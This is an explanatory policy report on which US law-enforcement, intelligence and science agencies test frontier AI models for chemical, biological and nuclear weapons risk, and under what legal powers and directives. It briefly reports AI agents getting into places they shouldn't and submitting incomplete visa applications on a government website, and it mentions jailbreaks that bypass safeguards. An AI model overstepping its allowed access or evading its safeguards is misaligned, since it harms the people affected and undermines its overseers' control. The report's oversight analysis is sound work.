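# Law-enforcement and intelligence agencies in the vetting of AI models for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons risk

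## The risk, the agencies and their legal powers

Vetting an AI model for weapons risk means finding out whether the model would help someone build or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The vetting concentrates on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. In the United States, the companies that build these models do much of the vetting themselves, but they lack some of the information they need. The law keeps nuclear weapon designs secret, and intelligence agencies and the police hold the best records of what terrorists and hostile states have tried and where they got stuck. The government therefore takes part, through agencies that mostly predate the technology and have very different legal powers.

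### Uplift and safeguards

Testers want to measure a model's uplift, which is how much it raises a person's chance of causing harm compared with the tools they would have without it. For a harmless example, suppose 100 people who have never repaired a washing machine have to replace a worn bearing in one, with a day, a toolbox and an internet search. Another 100 get the same things plus an AI model. If 30 in the first group succeed and 45 in the second, the uplift is 15 percentage points.

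Uplift is hard to measure mostly because it depends on what people could do without the model. A model that reproduces a repair manual word for word might add nothing, because the person could have found the manual with a search. A model that knows less might add a lot if it can interpret a photo of the stuck part and point to the clip the person missed. A high score on a virology exam is therefore weak evidence of uplift on its own, because the exam measures what the model knows, not what a person could have found without it.

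Testers cannot run the real task with weapons, so they use substitutes. The result also depends on who is using the model, since a novice and a trained chemist need different help. Because attacks of this kind are rare, the choice of units greatly affects how large the uplift appears. If a model raises a plot's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, the uplift is 0.2 percentage points, but the chance has tripled. For an attack that would kill 10,000 people, the expected toll per attempt rises from 10 deaths to 30.

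Mary Ellen Callahan, who then ran the weapons of mass destruction office at the Department of Homeland Security, described the threat in similar terms in GZERO Media's *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat* (2024), as low probability but high impact. She took some comfort in how hard it remained to physically make such a weapon, with many steps between an idea and its execution. The models of 2024 were far weaker than today's, but her point was as much about materials and practical skill as about software, and it still explains why someone who gets a correct answer from a model would have more work to do before they had a weapon.

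Safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitoring and account rules that keep a model from helping with harm. One common safeguard is a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmless and concerning. Testers can measure what a model is able to do with its safeguards off, or how well the safeguards hold against someone determined to get past them. Strong safeguards can make up for dangerous capabilities, but only while the developer controls access to the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, after which the developer cannot monitor or withdraw it.

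### Four kinds of work

People often speak of "the security agencies" vetting AI, as if this were one job. It is at least four.

Technical testing establishes what a model can do. It requires scientists, computers and access to the model, but not a suspect. Intelligence work examines which people and states intend harm, what they have tried and what they still lack. It can make technical tests more realistic, because testers who know where real plots failed know which kinds of help from a model would matter. Criminal investigation starts from a suspected crime and has to produce evidence that a court will accept. Regulation sets rules on who may possess or release what, and penalties for breaking them.

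An agency's expertise in one of these jobs does not give it legal authority to do another. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body known as the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, can conclude that a model gives dangerous uplift, but it cannot open a case against a user. The FBI can, but it has no power to order the model off the market.

| Agency | Main kind of work | What it brings to weapons risk |
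|---|---|---|
| CAISI (Commerce Department) | Technical testing | Tests frontier models and chairs the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency testing group |
| National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and the national laboratories (Energy Department) | Technical testing | Knowledge of nuclear weapons and materials, much of it classified |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Intelligence | Intercepts foreign communications; its director applies a classified cyber threshold to models under Executive Order 14409 |
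| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | Intelligence | Human sources abroad; analysis of foreign weapons programs |
| FBI | Criminal investigation and domestic intelligence | Investigates weapons crimes; keeps specialist agents in its field offices |
| Department of Homeland Security | Intelligence, detection and preparedness | Radiation detection at the border, training, information sharing |
| Defense Department | Technical expertise and military intelligence | Laboratories for chemical and biological defense |
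| Health agencies, chiefly the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | Regulation of pathogens; scientific advice | Control over which laboratories may hold the most dangerous agents |

Homeland Security's entry in the table would have been different two years ago. Its Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, which Callahan ran, wrote the department's 2024 report to President Biden on AI and CBRN threats. Callahan told GZERO Media that the office concentrated on chemistry and biology partly because AI-assisted work was further along in those fields and partly because the Energy Department was writing a separate, classified report on radiological and nuclear threats. The departments divided the work by expertise, and that division still explains much of the table.

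Congress has since allowed the administration to dismantle the office completely. The department normally needs explicit permission from Congress to reorganize itself, and the 2026 spending law gave that permission, with instructions on where the office's programs and resources should go (Painter, *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations*, 2026). Customs and Border Protection received about $42 million worth of radiation-detection work and equipment, based on figures in the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026). The administration has proposed moving the office's research to the department's cybersecurity agency.

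Coyle (2026) goes further in *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, reporting that the office no longer exists. He says its training staff now work for the Federal Emergency Management Agency and a civil-service coordinator has replaced the assistant secretary, which he expects to reduce the subject's influence in the department. Coyle writes a specialist blog and began from a former program manager's LinkedIn post, so his account of the personnel changes is weaker evidence than the two congressional reports, though it is consistent with them. For AI vetting, this means the department has lost the single office that had built up an understanding of chemical and biological misuse.

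### The FBI's position

The FBI is both a police force and an intelligence agency, and it combines the two roles more than any other agency in the table. Executive Order 12333, which divided intelligence work among American agencies in 1981, gives the FBI's director authority to collect foreign intelligence and conduct counterintelligence inside the United States, under the attorney general's supervision. An FBI agent who learns of a possible plot can therefore treat it as intelligence, as a criminal case, or both.

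In 2006 the FBI set up a Weapons of Mass Destruction Directorate within its National Security Branch. The FBI's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* page, as archived in December 2022, divides the Directorate's work into preparedness, countermeasures, investigations and operations, and intelligence. The countermeasures staff dealt with universities and industry to protect advances in biotechnology from misuse. This work was probably closer to AI vetting than any of the old Directorate's other duties, although the page does not mention AI.

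Outside headquarters, the work falls to WMD coordinators, special agents who serve as the local experts. In a slide presentation, the FBI (2022) put their number at 56, which matches the number of field offices, and listed 300 assistant coordinators. Their main method is what the bureau calls setting tripwires. According to an older copy of the FBI's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* page, from 2018, coordinators regularly meet people in industry, universities, public health and local policing, explain what a worrying sign would look like, and so build a network of people prepared to call when they see one. The bureau made awareness videos for shop cashiers and laboratory staff on the same principle. An AI company that notices a user asking worrying questions is in much the same position as those cashiers, except that it has a transcript of the conversation, and separate rules govern when it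 may share that transcript.

It is unclear whether the Directorate still exists as a separate unit. In its March 2026 budget request, the FBI (2026) describes a "Weapons of Mass Destruction Program" inside the Counterterrorism Division, and its list of the National Security Branch's components does not include a WMD Directorate. A February 2026 copy of the Department of Justice's *Federal Bureau of Investigation* page still has an organization chart showing the Directorate at the same level as the Counterterrorism Division.

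The budget request is a better guide than the chart because it is later and the bureau wrote it for Congress. The chart also looks out of date elsewhere, since it shows a separate Intelligence Branch, whereas the request places the Directorate of Intelligence inside the National Security Branch. This evidence suggests that the FBI had folded its WMD work into counterterrorism by March 2026, though the request gives neither a date nor a reason for the move. A lower place in the organization does not prove that the work has shrunk, and the FBI still claims the lead in federal law enforcement and domestic intelligence against WMD threats. The count of coordinators dates from 2022 and may have changed.

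### The weapons crimes

The main federal crimes involving chemical, biological and nuclear weapons are in four sections of Title 18, the federal criminal code. Section 175 makes it a crime to develop, acquire or possess a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon, punishable by up to life in prison. Section 229 sets out similar crimes for chemical weapons and implements US obligations under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Section 831 covers crimes involving nuclear material, including stealing it and, in dangerous circumstances, possessing or transferring it without lawful authority. Section 2332a makes it a crime to use a weapon of mass destruction, or to threaten, attempt or conspire to use one.

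The last of these, section 2332a, defines a weapon of mass destruction to include poison, disease and radiation, but also any "destructive device", a category that the FBI slides illustrate with bombs, grenades, rockets, missiles and mines. Federal prosecutors used the section against the surviving Boston Marathon bomber, whose weapons were pressure cookers packed with explosive. The bureau accordingly trains its coordinators in explosives as well as the four CBRN subjects. A rise in federal "WMD" cases may therefore reflect only more pipe bombs, and would be poor evidence that AI models were spreading biological or nuclear know-how.

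The courts have narrowed the statutes. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that section 229 did not cover a woman who had smeared irritant chemicals on a rival's door handle and mailbox. The Court concluded that Congress meant to outlaw chemical weapons, not to make every local assault with a chemical a treaty matter.

All four sections cover people who make, hold, use or threaten to use weapons, or who try to. A person who only asks a chatbot about nerve agents has probably committed none of these crimes, because an attempt requires both intent and a substantial step toward the act, though the conversation could later help prove intent. Another law, Section 842(p), forbids teaching someone to make a weapon of mass destruction or distributing information on how to do it, but only if the person sharing the information intends it to be used for a violent federal crime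 or knows that the recipient plans one. A company that releases a general-purpose model without such intent or knowledge seems to fall outside this law. Criminal law therefore gives the FBI considerable power over dangerous users but very little over the decision to release a model.

### Limits on the agencies

The foreign intelligence agencies may not freely collect information on people in the United States. The law that created the CIA in 1947 denies it police powers and any internal security function. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act generally requires an order from a special court before the government wiretaps someone inside the country for intelligence purposes. Under Executive Order 12333, agencies may collect information about "US persons" only for listed purposes and under procedures that the attorney general has approved. The term covers citizens, permanent residents and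 most companies incorporated in the United States.

These limits affect some parts of AI vetting more than others. The surveillance rules hardly apply to an NSA analyst who types questions into a model, because she isn't spying on anyone. They start to restrict an agency when it wants to see what other people have typed. The developer is usually a US person as well, so an agency cannot treat an American AI company as it would a foreign laboratory, although the company can consent to share what it knows.

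Homeland Security's intelligence office works under tighter rules. According to Painter, the 2026 spending law bars it from collecting intelligence on journalists doing their jobs, and from interviewing people who face criminal charges unless they agree after talking to a lawyer. It may interview a US person to gather intelligence only if the facts give it reason to believe that the person may hold significant foreign intelligence. A worrying chat log from an American with no foreign ties would be unlikely to meet that test.

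The FBI has more freedom to act, and the attorney general sets most of its limits. Guidelines issued in 2008 let agents open an "assessment" for a legitimate purpose without any particular factual suspicion, but reserve more intrusive methods for investigations based on some information or allegation. They also forbid investigating people solely for what they lawfully say. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 keeps soldiers out of ordinary policing, but Congress has made exceptions that let the attorney general ask for military help in emergencies involving biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

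None of these agencies has a general power to license AI models. By contrast, a laboratory that wants to keep the anthrax bacterium must register with the CDC or the Department of Agriculture, and the FBI's Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group screens the people who will handle it. A company needs no comparable permit to release a frontier model. If an agency finds that a model would seriously help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, it can warn the developer, brief the White House or look for an existing law that applies, but the developer still decides whether to release the model.

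Callahan told GZERO Media in 2024 that her department was not seeking new legal powers "in the first instance". She said it could already use export controls, technology-transfer rules and the companies' voluntary commitments, and that it might reconsider if gaps appeared.

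## What each US agency is assigned to do today

No US agency has the authority to license AI models, so presidents have used executive orders and national security memoranda to decide which agencies examine them. These directives bind federal agencies, but they bind companies only where a statute allows it. A later president can cancel them with a signature, which has happened twice in this field since 2023.

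As of November 2026, the NSA has the clearest public assignment to judge how dangerous a new model is, but it covers only cyber capability. In 2024, President Biden divided the testing of models for nuclear, chemical and biological risks among several agencies. President Trump rescinded those assignments in June 2026, and the public text of the memorandum that replaced them contains nothing about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

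### Biden's division of the work

Executive Order 14110, Biden's first directive on the subject (White House, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, 2023), defined a "dual-use foundation model" as, roughly, a large general-purpose model that is good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to be good at them. Its first example of such a task was making it much easier for non-experts to design, produce, obtain or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. A model that could give this help met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, such as training it to refuse.

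The order gave the Commerce Department, acting through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), 270 days to write guidelines for testing such models, in consultation with the Energy and Homeland Security departments. The guidelines were to cover red-teaming, in which testers act as someone trying to misuse the system, and benchmarks for harmful capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity. Energy also had to build tools for evaluating nuclear, chemical and biological threats. Homeland Security had to write the report on CBRN misuse that Callahan's office produced. Companies training the largest models had to give Commerce the results of their own red-team tests.

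Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. A second Biden directive, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25, stayed in force for more than 16 months after that. Biden had signed it on 24 October 2024. It remains the most detailed public plan for who should test AI models for weapons risk and the best baseline for judging the agencies' later instructions.

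Biden divided the testing partly by subject and partly by whether it was classified. The US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, became the government's main point of contact with AI developers. It was to lead voluntary, unclassified testing before release, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and models' ability to act on their own. It had to test at least two frontier models within 180 days if the companies cooperated. It did not cover nuclear risk because the Energy Department led that work.

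The NSA had 120 days to develop classified tests of whether a model could speed up cyberattacks. The Department of Energy had the same 120 days to develop tests for nuclear and radiological risk, mainly through the NNSA. The NNSA's facilities had to be equipped to handle "restricted data", the legal category for nuclear weapon secrets, and to receive a company's model quickly and securely. The NNSA had 30 days after receiving a model to finish a first evaluation. It was to test the model as supplied and, where appropriate, after extra training that might bring out more of its ability.

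Responsibility for chemical and biological testing was less settled. CAISI's predecessor led the unclassified tests. For the classified tests, Biden asked it, Energy and Homeland Security to write a roadmap within 210 days, in consultation with the Defense Department. Homeland Security would supply information about threats and help interpret the results, and Energy would set up a pilot project to provide secure facilities. The roadmap also had to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for offensive weapons development, which can happen when a government secretly studies how an attack might work.

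Nuclear testing therefore had an owner and a time limit, while classified chemical and biological testing had a plan to write a plan.

The White House memorandum also required any agency that tested a model to share its findings with the institute within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. If an agency concluded that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute would tell the developer and pass on any recommended fix. The institute and the Energy Department each had to report to the president at least once a year, and the department had to include a recommendation on whether anything needed correcting.

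The FBI had almost no part in this vetting. Biden addressed the memorandum to its director, among other officials, but the section on managing AI risks mentions the bureau only once, as one of several agencies that were to publish unclassified advice on AI cyber vulnerabilities. Nobody asked the bureau to share what it knew about people who had tried to make chemical or biological weapons.

All the testing deadlines fell after Biden left office. The first was 21 February 2025, and the deadline for the first annual reports and Energy's pilot project was 21 July. The memorandum is good evidence of how his administration wanted to divide the work, but readers can infer little from it about what the agencies did under the next one.

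### The TRAINS Taskforce

One part of the plan did start under Biden, on 20 November 2024, when the U.S. AI Safety Institute announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the members would work together on new evaluation methods, risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. The subjects included radiological and nuclear security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

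Besides the institute itself, the founding members were:

- the Defense Department, including its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the NSA
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)
- the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main medical research agency

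The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists the taskforce's ten national laboratories: Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Sandia and Savannah River. Three of them, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, design and maintain American nuclear weapons, so the taskforce had expertise in nuclear weapons from the beginning.

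It had less expertise in what criminals and terrorists do. The founding members did not include the FBI, any other part of the Justice Department, or the CDC, which controls access to the most dangerous pathogens. The NSA was the only intelligence agency that NIST named. Homeland Security could have supplied some expertise in chemical and biological plots, but it has since lost the office that specialized in them.

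The taskforce's membership has grown from the six agencies listed in the original announcement to more than 10, according to NIST's May 2026 update to its page. If NIST counted the same way both times, at least five agencies have joined. The update does not name them. The FBI may well be one, so its absence from the original list does not prove that it has no part in the taskforce today.

TRAINS coordinates work among agencies, and nothing in the announcement gives it power over companies. It cannot demand a model from a developer or delay a release. Its testing depends on its members' resources, including any access CAISI has agreed with developers.

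### The AI Action Plan

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 kept the general idea of Biden's arrangement but left out most of the detail. It recommended that CAISI lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with the developers and with agencies with expertise in cyber, CBRN and explosives. It also recommended that CAISI, the national security agencies and research institutions build and update the necessary tests.

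This is still the clearest public statement from the Trump administration that someone should test models for weapons risk. But the plan only recommends policies. It has no equivalent of the NNSA's 30-day limit and does not specify which agency should handle nuclear, chemical or biological questions. These omissions mattered little in 2025, when the 2024 memorandum was still in force and supplied the detail, but they matter much more now.

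### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), out of concern about hacking. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, the newest models could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software faster than defenders could repair them. Anthropic had delayed the release of one such model, Claude Mythos, and first shared a preview with 150 organizations important to cyber defense.

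Under the order, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Defense Department (now called the Department of War in federal documents).

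The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask the government whether a model it is developing would count as a covered model. If so, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days. It can also help choose "trusted partners" who will get early access to the model to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer's planned release to other trusted partners, although Breaking Defense describes them as a period before publication. The government would therefore see the model first, followed by the trusted partners and, presumably some time later, the public. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump rejected it hours before he was due to sign it in May, and said afterwards that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

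A company can decline to hand over its model, but it cannot opt out of the assessment. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, complained in a post quoted by Breaking Defense that the NSA decides by a classified benchmark "you can't see or contest". He is right that the label is not voluntary, though the order allows the agencies to share their assessments with developers where appropriate. The label also has limited consequences, because the section that creates it expressly rules out using it to authorize any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit for new models.

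The White House order contains no chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear test, and no threshold for any of those risks. The Energy Department, which holds the nuclear expertise, has no named role in the section on frontier models. Commerce, whose center chairs TRAINS, must be consulted on the design of the process, but the order does not require the NSA's director to consult it on the determination. That left Commerce in a weak position in its dispute with the intelligence agencies over who should lead.

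A model could therefore raise concerns in biology without ever becoming a covered frontier model. This is not very likely with the leading general-purpose systems, since a model that is excellent at science is usually excellent at code too. It is more likely with a specialized model trained on genetic or chemical data, which might be useless to a hacker. Even when a model does cross the cyber threshold, the order does not require anyone to use the 30 days to ask it about pathogens. Agencies with access might do so on their own initiative if the terms of access allowed it.

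In the order, Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into or damage computers, or who use it during a break-in to further another crime. The order cites the federal laws on identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud, along with "all other applicable Federal criminal laws", but only in connection with illegal access to a computer. The priority would cover someone who used a model to hack into a laboratory and steal its pathogen records, but not someone who used the same model to plan a poisoning without hacking anything. The FBI could still investigate the planned poisoning under the weapons statutes, as it could before the order.

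### The 2024 memorandum no longer stands

Three days later, on 5 June 2026, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in the national security agencies. The third section of that memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) gives the same interpretation. The 2024 division of nuclear, chemical and biological testing is therefore no longer in force.

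Nothing in the public text replaces it. The new memorandum is mostly about how the military and the intelligence community should buy and use AI, and how to stop a supplier from switching off a system they depend on. Two of its tasks look a little like vetting. Under the first, the Defense and Energy departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA had 120 days to form partnerships with willing AI companies. These may include joint red-teaming and shared threat intelligence, but their stated purpose is to protect American models, for example from "distillation", in which a rival trains a model on the answers of a better one. Under the second, the NSA, the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence had to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. These methods seem intended for systems the agencies themselves will use, although the wording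 could cover others.

The FBI's director is on Trump's list of addressees, as on Biden's, but Trump assigns the bureau no task by name, whereas Biden had asked it for advice on cyber vulnerabilities. Trump's list omits the secretaries of Commerce and of Health and Human Services, who both received Biden's memorandum.

Trump ordered a classified annex within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, which could contain a complete division of CBRN testing among the agencies. It would be odd, though, for the annex to give a large part of the testing to CAISI or the health agencies, because the memorandum is not addressed to their departments. Biden's memorandum also had a classified annex, but he set out the division of testing in the public part, so it does not have to be secret. Without a public version, companies and Congress cannot easily tell whether an agency has failed to do a job or was never assigned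 it.

The rescission ended an instruction but did not take away anyone's power to test. The White House memorandum includes the usual clause preserving agencies' legal authority, and the Energy Department's control of nuclear weapon secrets comes from the Atomic Energy Act. CAISI can keep testing models that developers agree to share. An agency that was already testing in May 2026 could lawfully continue in July.

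The agencies have lost the rules that connected them. Under the 2024 memorandum, if the NNSA found that a new model explained something about nuclear weapons that it shouldn't, it had to send its findings to CAISI within 30 days. CAISI had to be the one to approach the developer, and the president could expect to read about it in an annual report. No later public directive is known to contain such rules, though the NNSA and CAISI may still follow the old routine out of habit or by private agreement.

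It is also uncertain whether TRAINS still operates. Trump rescinded "associated guidance" without listing it. That phrase would naturally include documents that the White House issued under Biden's memorandum, but it is less clear whether it covers a working group. NIST had presented the taskforce as a way of carrying out that memorandum. NIST's latest count of the taskforce's members dates from a month before the rescission, so it doesn't show whether the taskforce survived. It has probably continued, because agencies generally don't need a presidential directive to cooperate and the Action Plan still recommends this kind of work.

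Observers disagree about whether the June directives make US policy more cautious. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the two together as a more cautious, custodial approach after a period in which the companies were fairly free to act as they chose. Small Wars Journal describes the memorandum as a move away from caution and towards speed. Both can be right, because Klare compares June 2026 with Trump's first year back in office, when the government had no process like the NSA's for judging new models, while Small Wars Journal compares the new memorandum with Biden's. On CBRN testing, the public record supports Small Wars Journal's view, because the June directives added a procedure for cyber risk and removed the one for weapons.

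### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the term his administration now prefers for AI. The Associated Press reported that the Accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the company's board. Trump has called it "morally binding", but MeriTalk describes its principles as voluntary. These arrangements are within companies and, as reported, do not give any agency a model to test.

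On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. He is a former federal prosecutor and a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* names the three officials who lead the force with him: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Defense Department's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. None of the four runs an agency that tests models for weapons risk, although Clayton coordinates the intelligence agencies that study foreign weapons programs.

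The Force's wider membership includes Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, according to a charter described in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The Force is to work with the Pentagon, the Justice Department, Homeland Security and the Federal Trade Commission. One of its committees deals with law enforcement and accountability. Its subjects include biosecurity and risks to finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services and the water supply. The final report to Trump and his chief of staff is to cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation.

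The first report the Force commissioned also covers biosecurity. After its first official meeting, on 15 October, the Force asked the president's council of science advisers to report on AI risk in three areas, according to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026): biosecurity and "dual-use applications" (technology with both peaceful and harmful uses), cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, and the control and accountability of models. Chemical weapons might come under dual-use applications, but neither Gold nor Hindustan Times mentions chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons as a separate subject.

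Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, describes two practical jobs. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, will run a working group on the Accord. Michael will build a system through which AI companies give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. If a jailbreak made a model willing to help with a weapon, a report to Michael's system could alert the government before anyone had used it. The warning system is probably the part of the Force's work that bears most directly on CBRN misuse, although the incidents that prompted it involved AI agents getting into places they shouldn't.

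The Force is considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk, so companies may not have a choice for long. Clayton told an interviewer on 17 October that people want to know the government is "the cop on the beat". He gave the example of a recent case in which Anthropic's agents had submitted incomplete visa applications on a State Department website during tests. However, the members did not discuss any new laws or rules at the first meeting, according to a White House account reported by Bloomberg and cited by Stan. The Force can recommend a legal duty to report, but Congress would probably have to create one.

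The Force has 120 days to report, but sources disagree about the start date. MeriTalk counts from Trump's announcement on 4 October, which makes the report due on 1 February 2027. Gold counts from the adoption of the charter on 15 October, which makes it due on 12 February. Until then, the Force's work on biosecurity is a study, and no agency has received a biological test to run as a result of it.

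Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the Force had no lasting strategy authorized by Congress, Hindustan Times reported. Her objection also applies to the earlier directives. Biden's order lasted less than 15 months and his memorandum less than 20, and laboratories can hardly plan years of testing around assignments that end so soon.

### The FBI's new assignment

The FBI gained a formal role in AI policy, on the enforcement side, in the autumn of 2026. Attorney General Todd Blanche created a Super Intelligence Task Force inside the Justice Department on 13 October, and the department announced it on 5 November. Its members include the FBI, the Criminal Division and the National Security Division, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The task force is also the department's main link to Clayton's Force, Dille reported in *Justice Department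 creates new task force to police AI misuse* (2026).

Blanche's task force has absorbed a group that the previous attorney general, Pam Bondi, set up in January 2026 through the memorandum *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). Bondi's group targeted state AI laws, which the administration regards as a patchwork that burdens companies. Blanche's task force has taken over its staff and open cases but focuses mainly on people who misuse AI.

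National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* lists the six tasks in Blanche's memorandum. The task force organizes the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI, keeps investigations from interfering with each other, recommends priorities, deals with Clayton's Force, continues the earlier group's work and writes guidance for prosecutors. The memorandum targets foreign states, international criminal organizations and anyone engaged in "fraud or other unlawful conduct", which is broad enough to include a person who uses a chatbot to prepare a chemical attack. None of the six tasks is specific to weapons.

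In such a case, the task force could ask the FBI and prosecutors to notify it when they open the investigation and again before they bring charges. They could skip the notice if they had to act quickly, for example because of an imminent threat to the public. From these notices, the department could gradually learn how often AI turns up in weapons cases, which would help anyone design a realistic test. But the six tasks do not include testing models or passing lessons from closed cases to CAISI or the NNSA. The FBI may pass on such lessons informally or through TRAINS, if it has joined.

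### Who is responsible for each risk

The table compares how tasks were divided among agencies in 2024 with what was publicly known of the division in November 2026. A gap means that no known public directive assigns the task, though an agency may still be doing it under its general legal powers, a private agreement or the classified annex.

| Risk or task | Assigned in 2024, now rescinded | Public assignment in November 2026 | Gap |
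|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber capability | CAISI's predecessor for unclassified tests; NSA for classified tests | NSA director makes the finding, using a process developed with the Treasury and CISA | Developers can refuse access |
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy Department, mainly through the NNSA | No specific order to test; the Action Plan recommends that CAISI lead, with expert agencies | No named agency for the tests, no time limit and no rule for sharing results |
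| Biological | CAISI's predecessor for unclassified tests; Energy, Homeland Security and the institute to plan classified tests | Same Action Plan recommendation; the president's science advisers are studying biosecurity | No agency under public orders to run classified tests |
| Chemical | Same as biological | Same Action Plan recommendation | Same as biological, and not a named subject of the science advisers' study |
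| Telling a developer about a dangerous result | CAISI's predecessor | For cyber, the agencies share assessments "as appropriate" | No named messenger for CBRN results |
| Warnings from companies about breaches and jailbreaks | None | Emil Michael is to build a reporting system | No general federal duty to report |
| Investigating people who misuse AI | None specific to CBRN | Justice Department task force, including the FBI | No stated route from FBI cases to the agencies that test models |

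## Choosing the agency that leads

No public order since June 2026 has named an agency to lead the testing of AI models for chemical, biological or nuclear risk. Officials have fought over who should lead AI testing in general, and members of Congress have proposed several different agencies to house it.

For weapons risk, the most workable lead agency is probably a civilian body that borrows experts from the agencies that hold the relevant secrets, with the Energy Department running the nuclear tests no matter which agency leads. CAISI comes closest to this, but its budget is tiny and it has lost much of its independence since the spring.

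### What a lead agency needs

A lead agency needs people who can draw out what a model can do and people who know how weapons programs fail, because the first group rarely has the second's knowledge. It also needs security clearances, secure computers and intelligence about real plots. Developers have to be willing to work with it, since no federal law requires them to hand over a model. The agency should be independent enough to report a finding that a company or the White House would rather not hear. Congress, the courts and the public should be able to learn what it decided and object.

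The lead agency also has to be quick. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) cites Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who pointed to a recent three-month period in which companies released six models. At that pace, an agency would have two models under review at any time if it spent 30 days on each, and six if it spent 90.

These needs conflict, because secret knowledge makes a test more realistic but also makes the result harder for outsiders to check. How much each need matters depends on whether testing is voluntary. While it is, companies may give no models to an agency they distrust, however expert its staff. If Congress made testing compulsory, trust would matter less, and independence and a right of appeal would matter more.

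The ratings below are rough, and they apply to weapons risk, not to AI policy in general.

| | CAISI with borrowed experts | Intelligence center | Energy Department | New agency or coordinating office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Good on models, borrowed on weapons | Strong on hacking, thinner on biology and chemistry | Strongest on nuclear, substantial on biology | None until it hires or borrows |
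| Access to secrets | Through partners | Best on plots and foreign programs | Best on weapon designs | Depends on the law that creates it |
| Developers' cooperation | Good so far | Uncertain outside cyber | Probably good | Uncertain, unless the law compels it |
| Independence | Weak since mid-2026 | Weak | Fair, but the department also promotes AI | Strong for a commission, weak for a White House office |
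| Speed | Experienced but short of staff | Could start with existing cyber staff | Good for nuclear tests | Slow to set up |
| Answerability | Good when it can publish | Poor | Mixed | Good if Congress creates it |

### The dispute of May 2026

The dispute was more about hacking than weapons. It followed Anthropic's announcement in April of Mythos, the model that also prompted Executive Order 14409. That month the White House forced CAISI's new director to resign within days of starting work. He had been a researcher at Anthropic, and some officials thought he was forced out because of the administration's feud with the company, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

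On 5 May CAISI announced that it would test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI before release. By the end of that week it had taken the announcement down on White House instructions. Staff did not learn why, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*.

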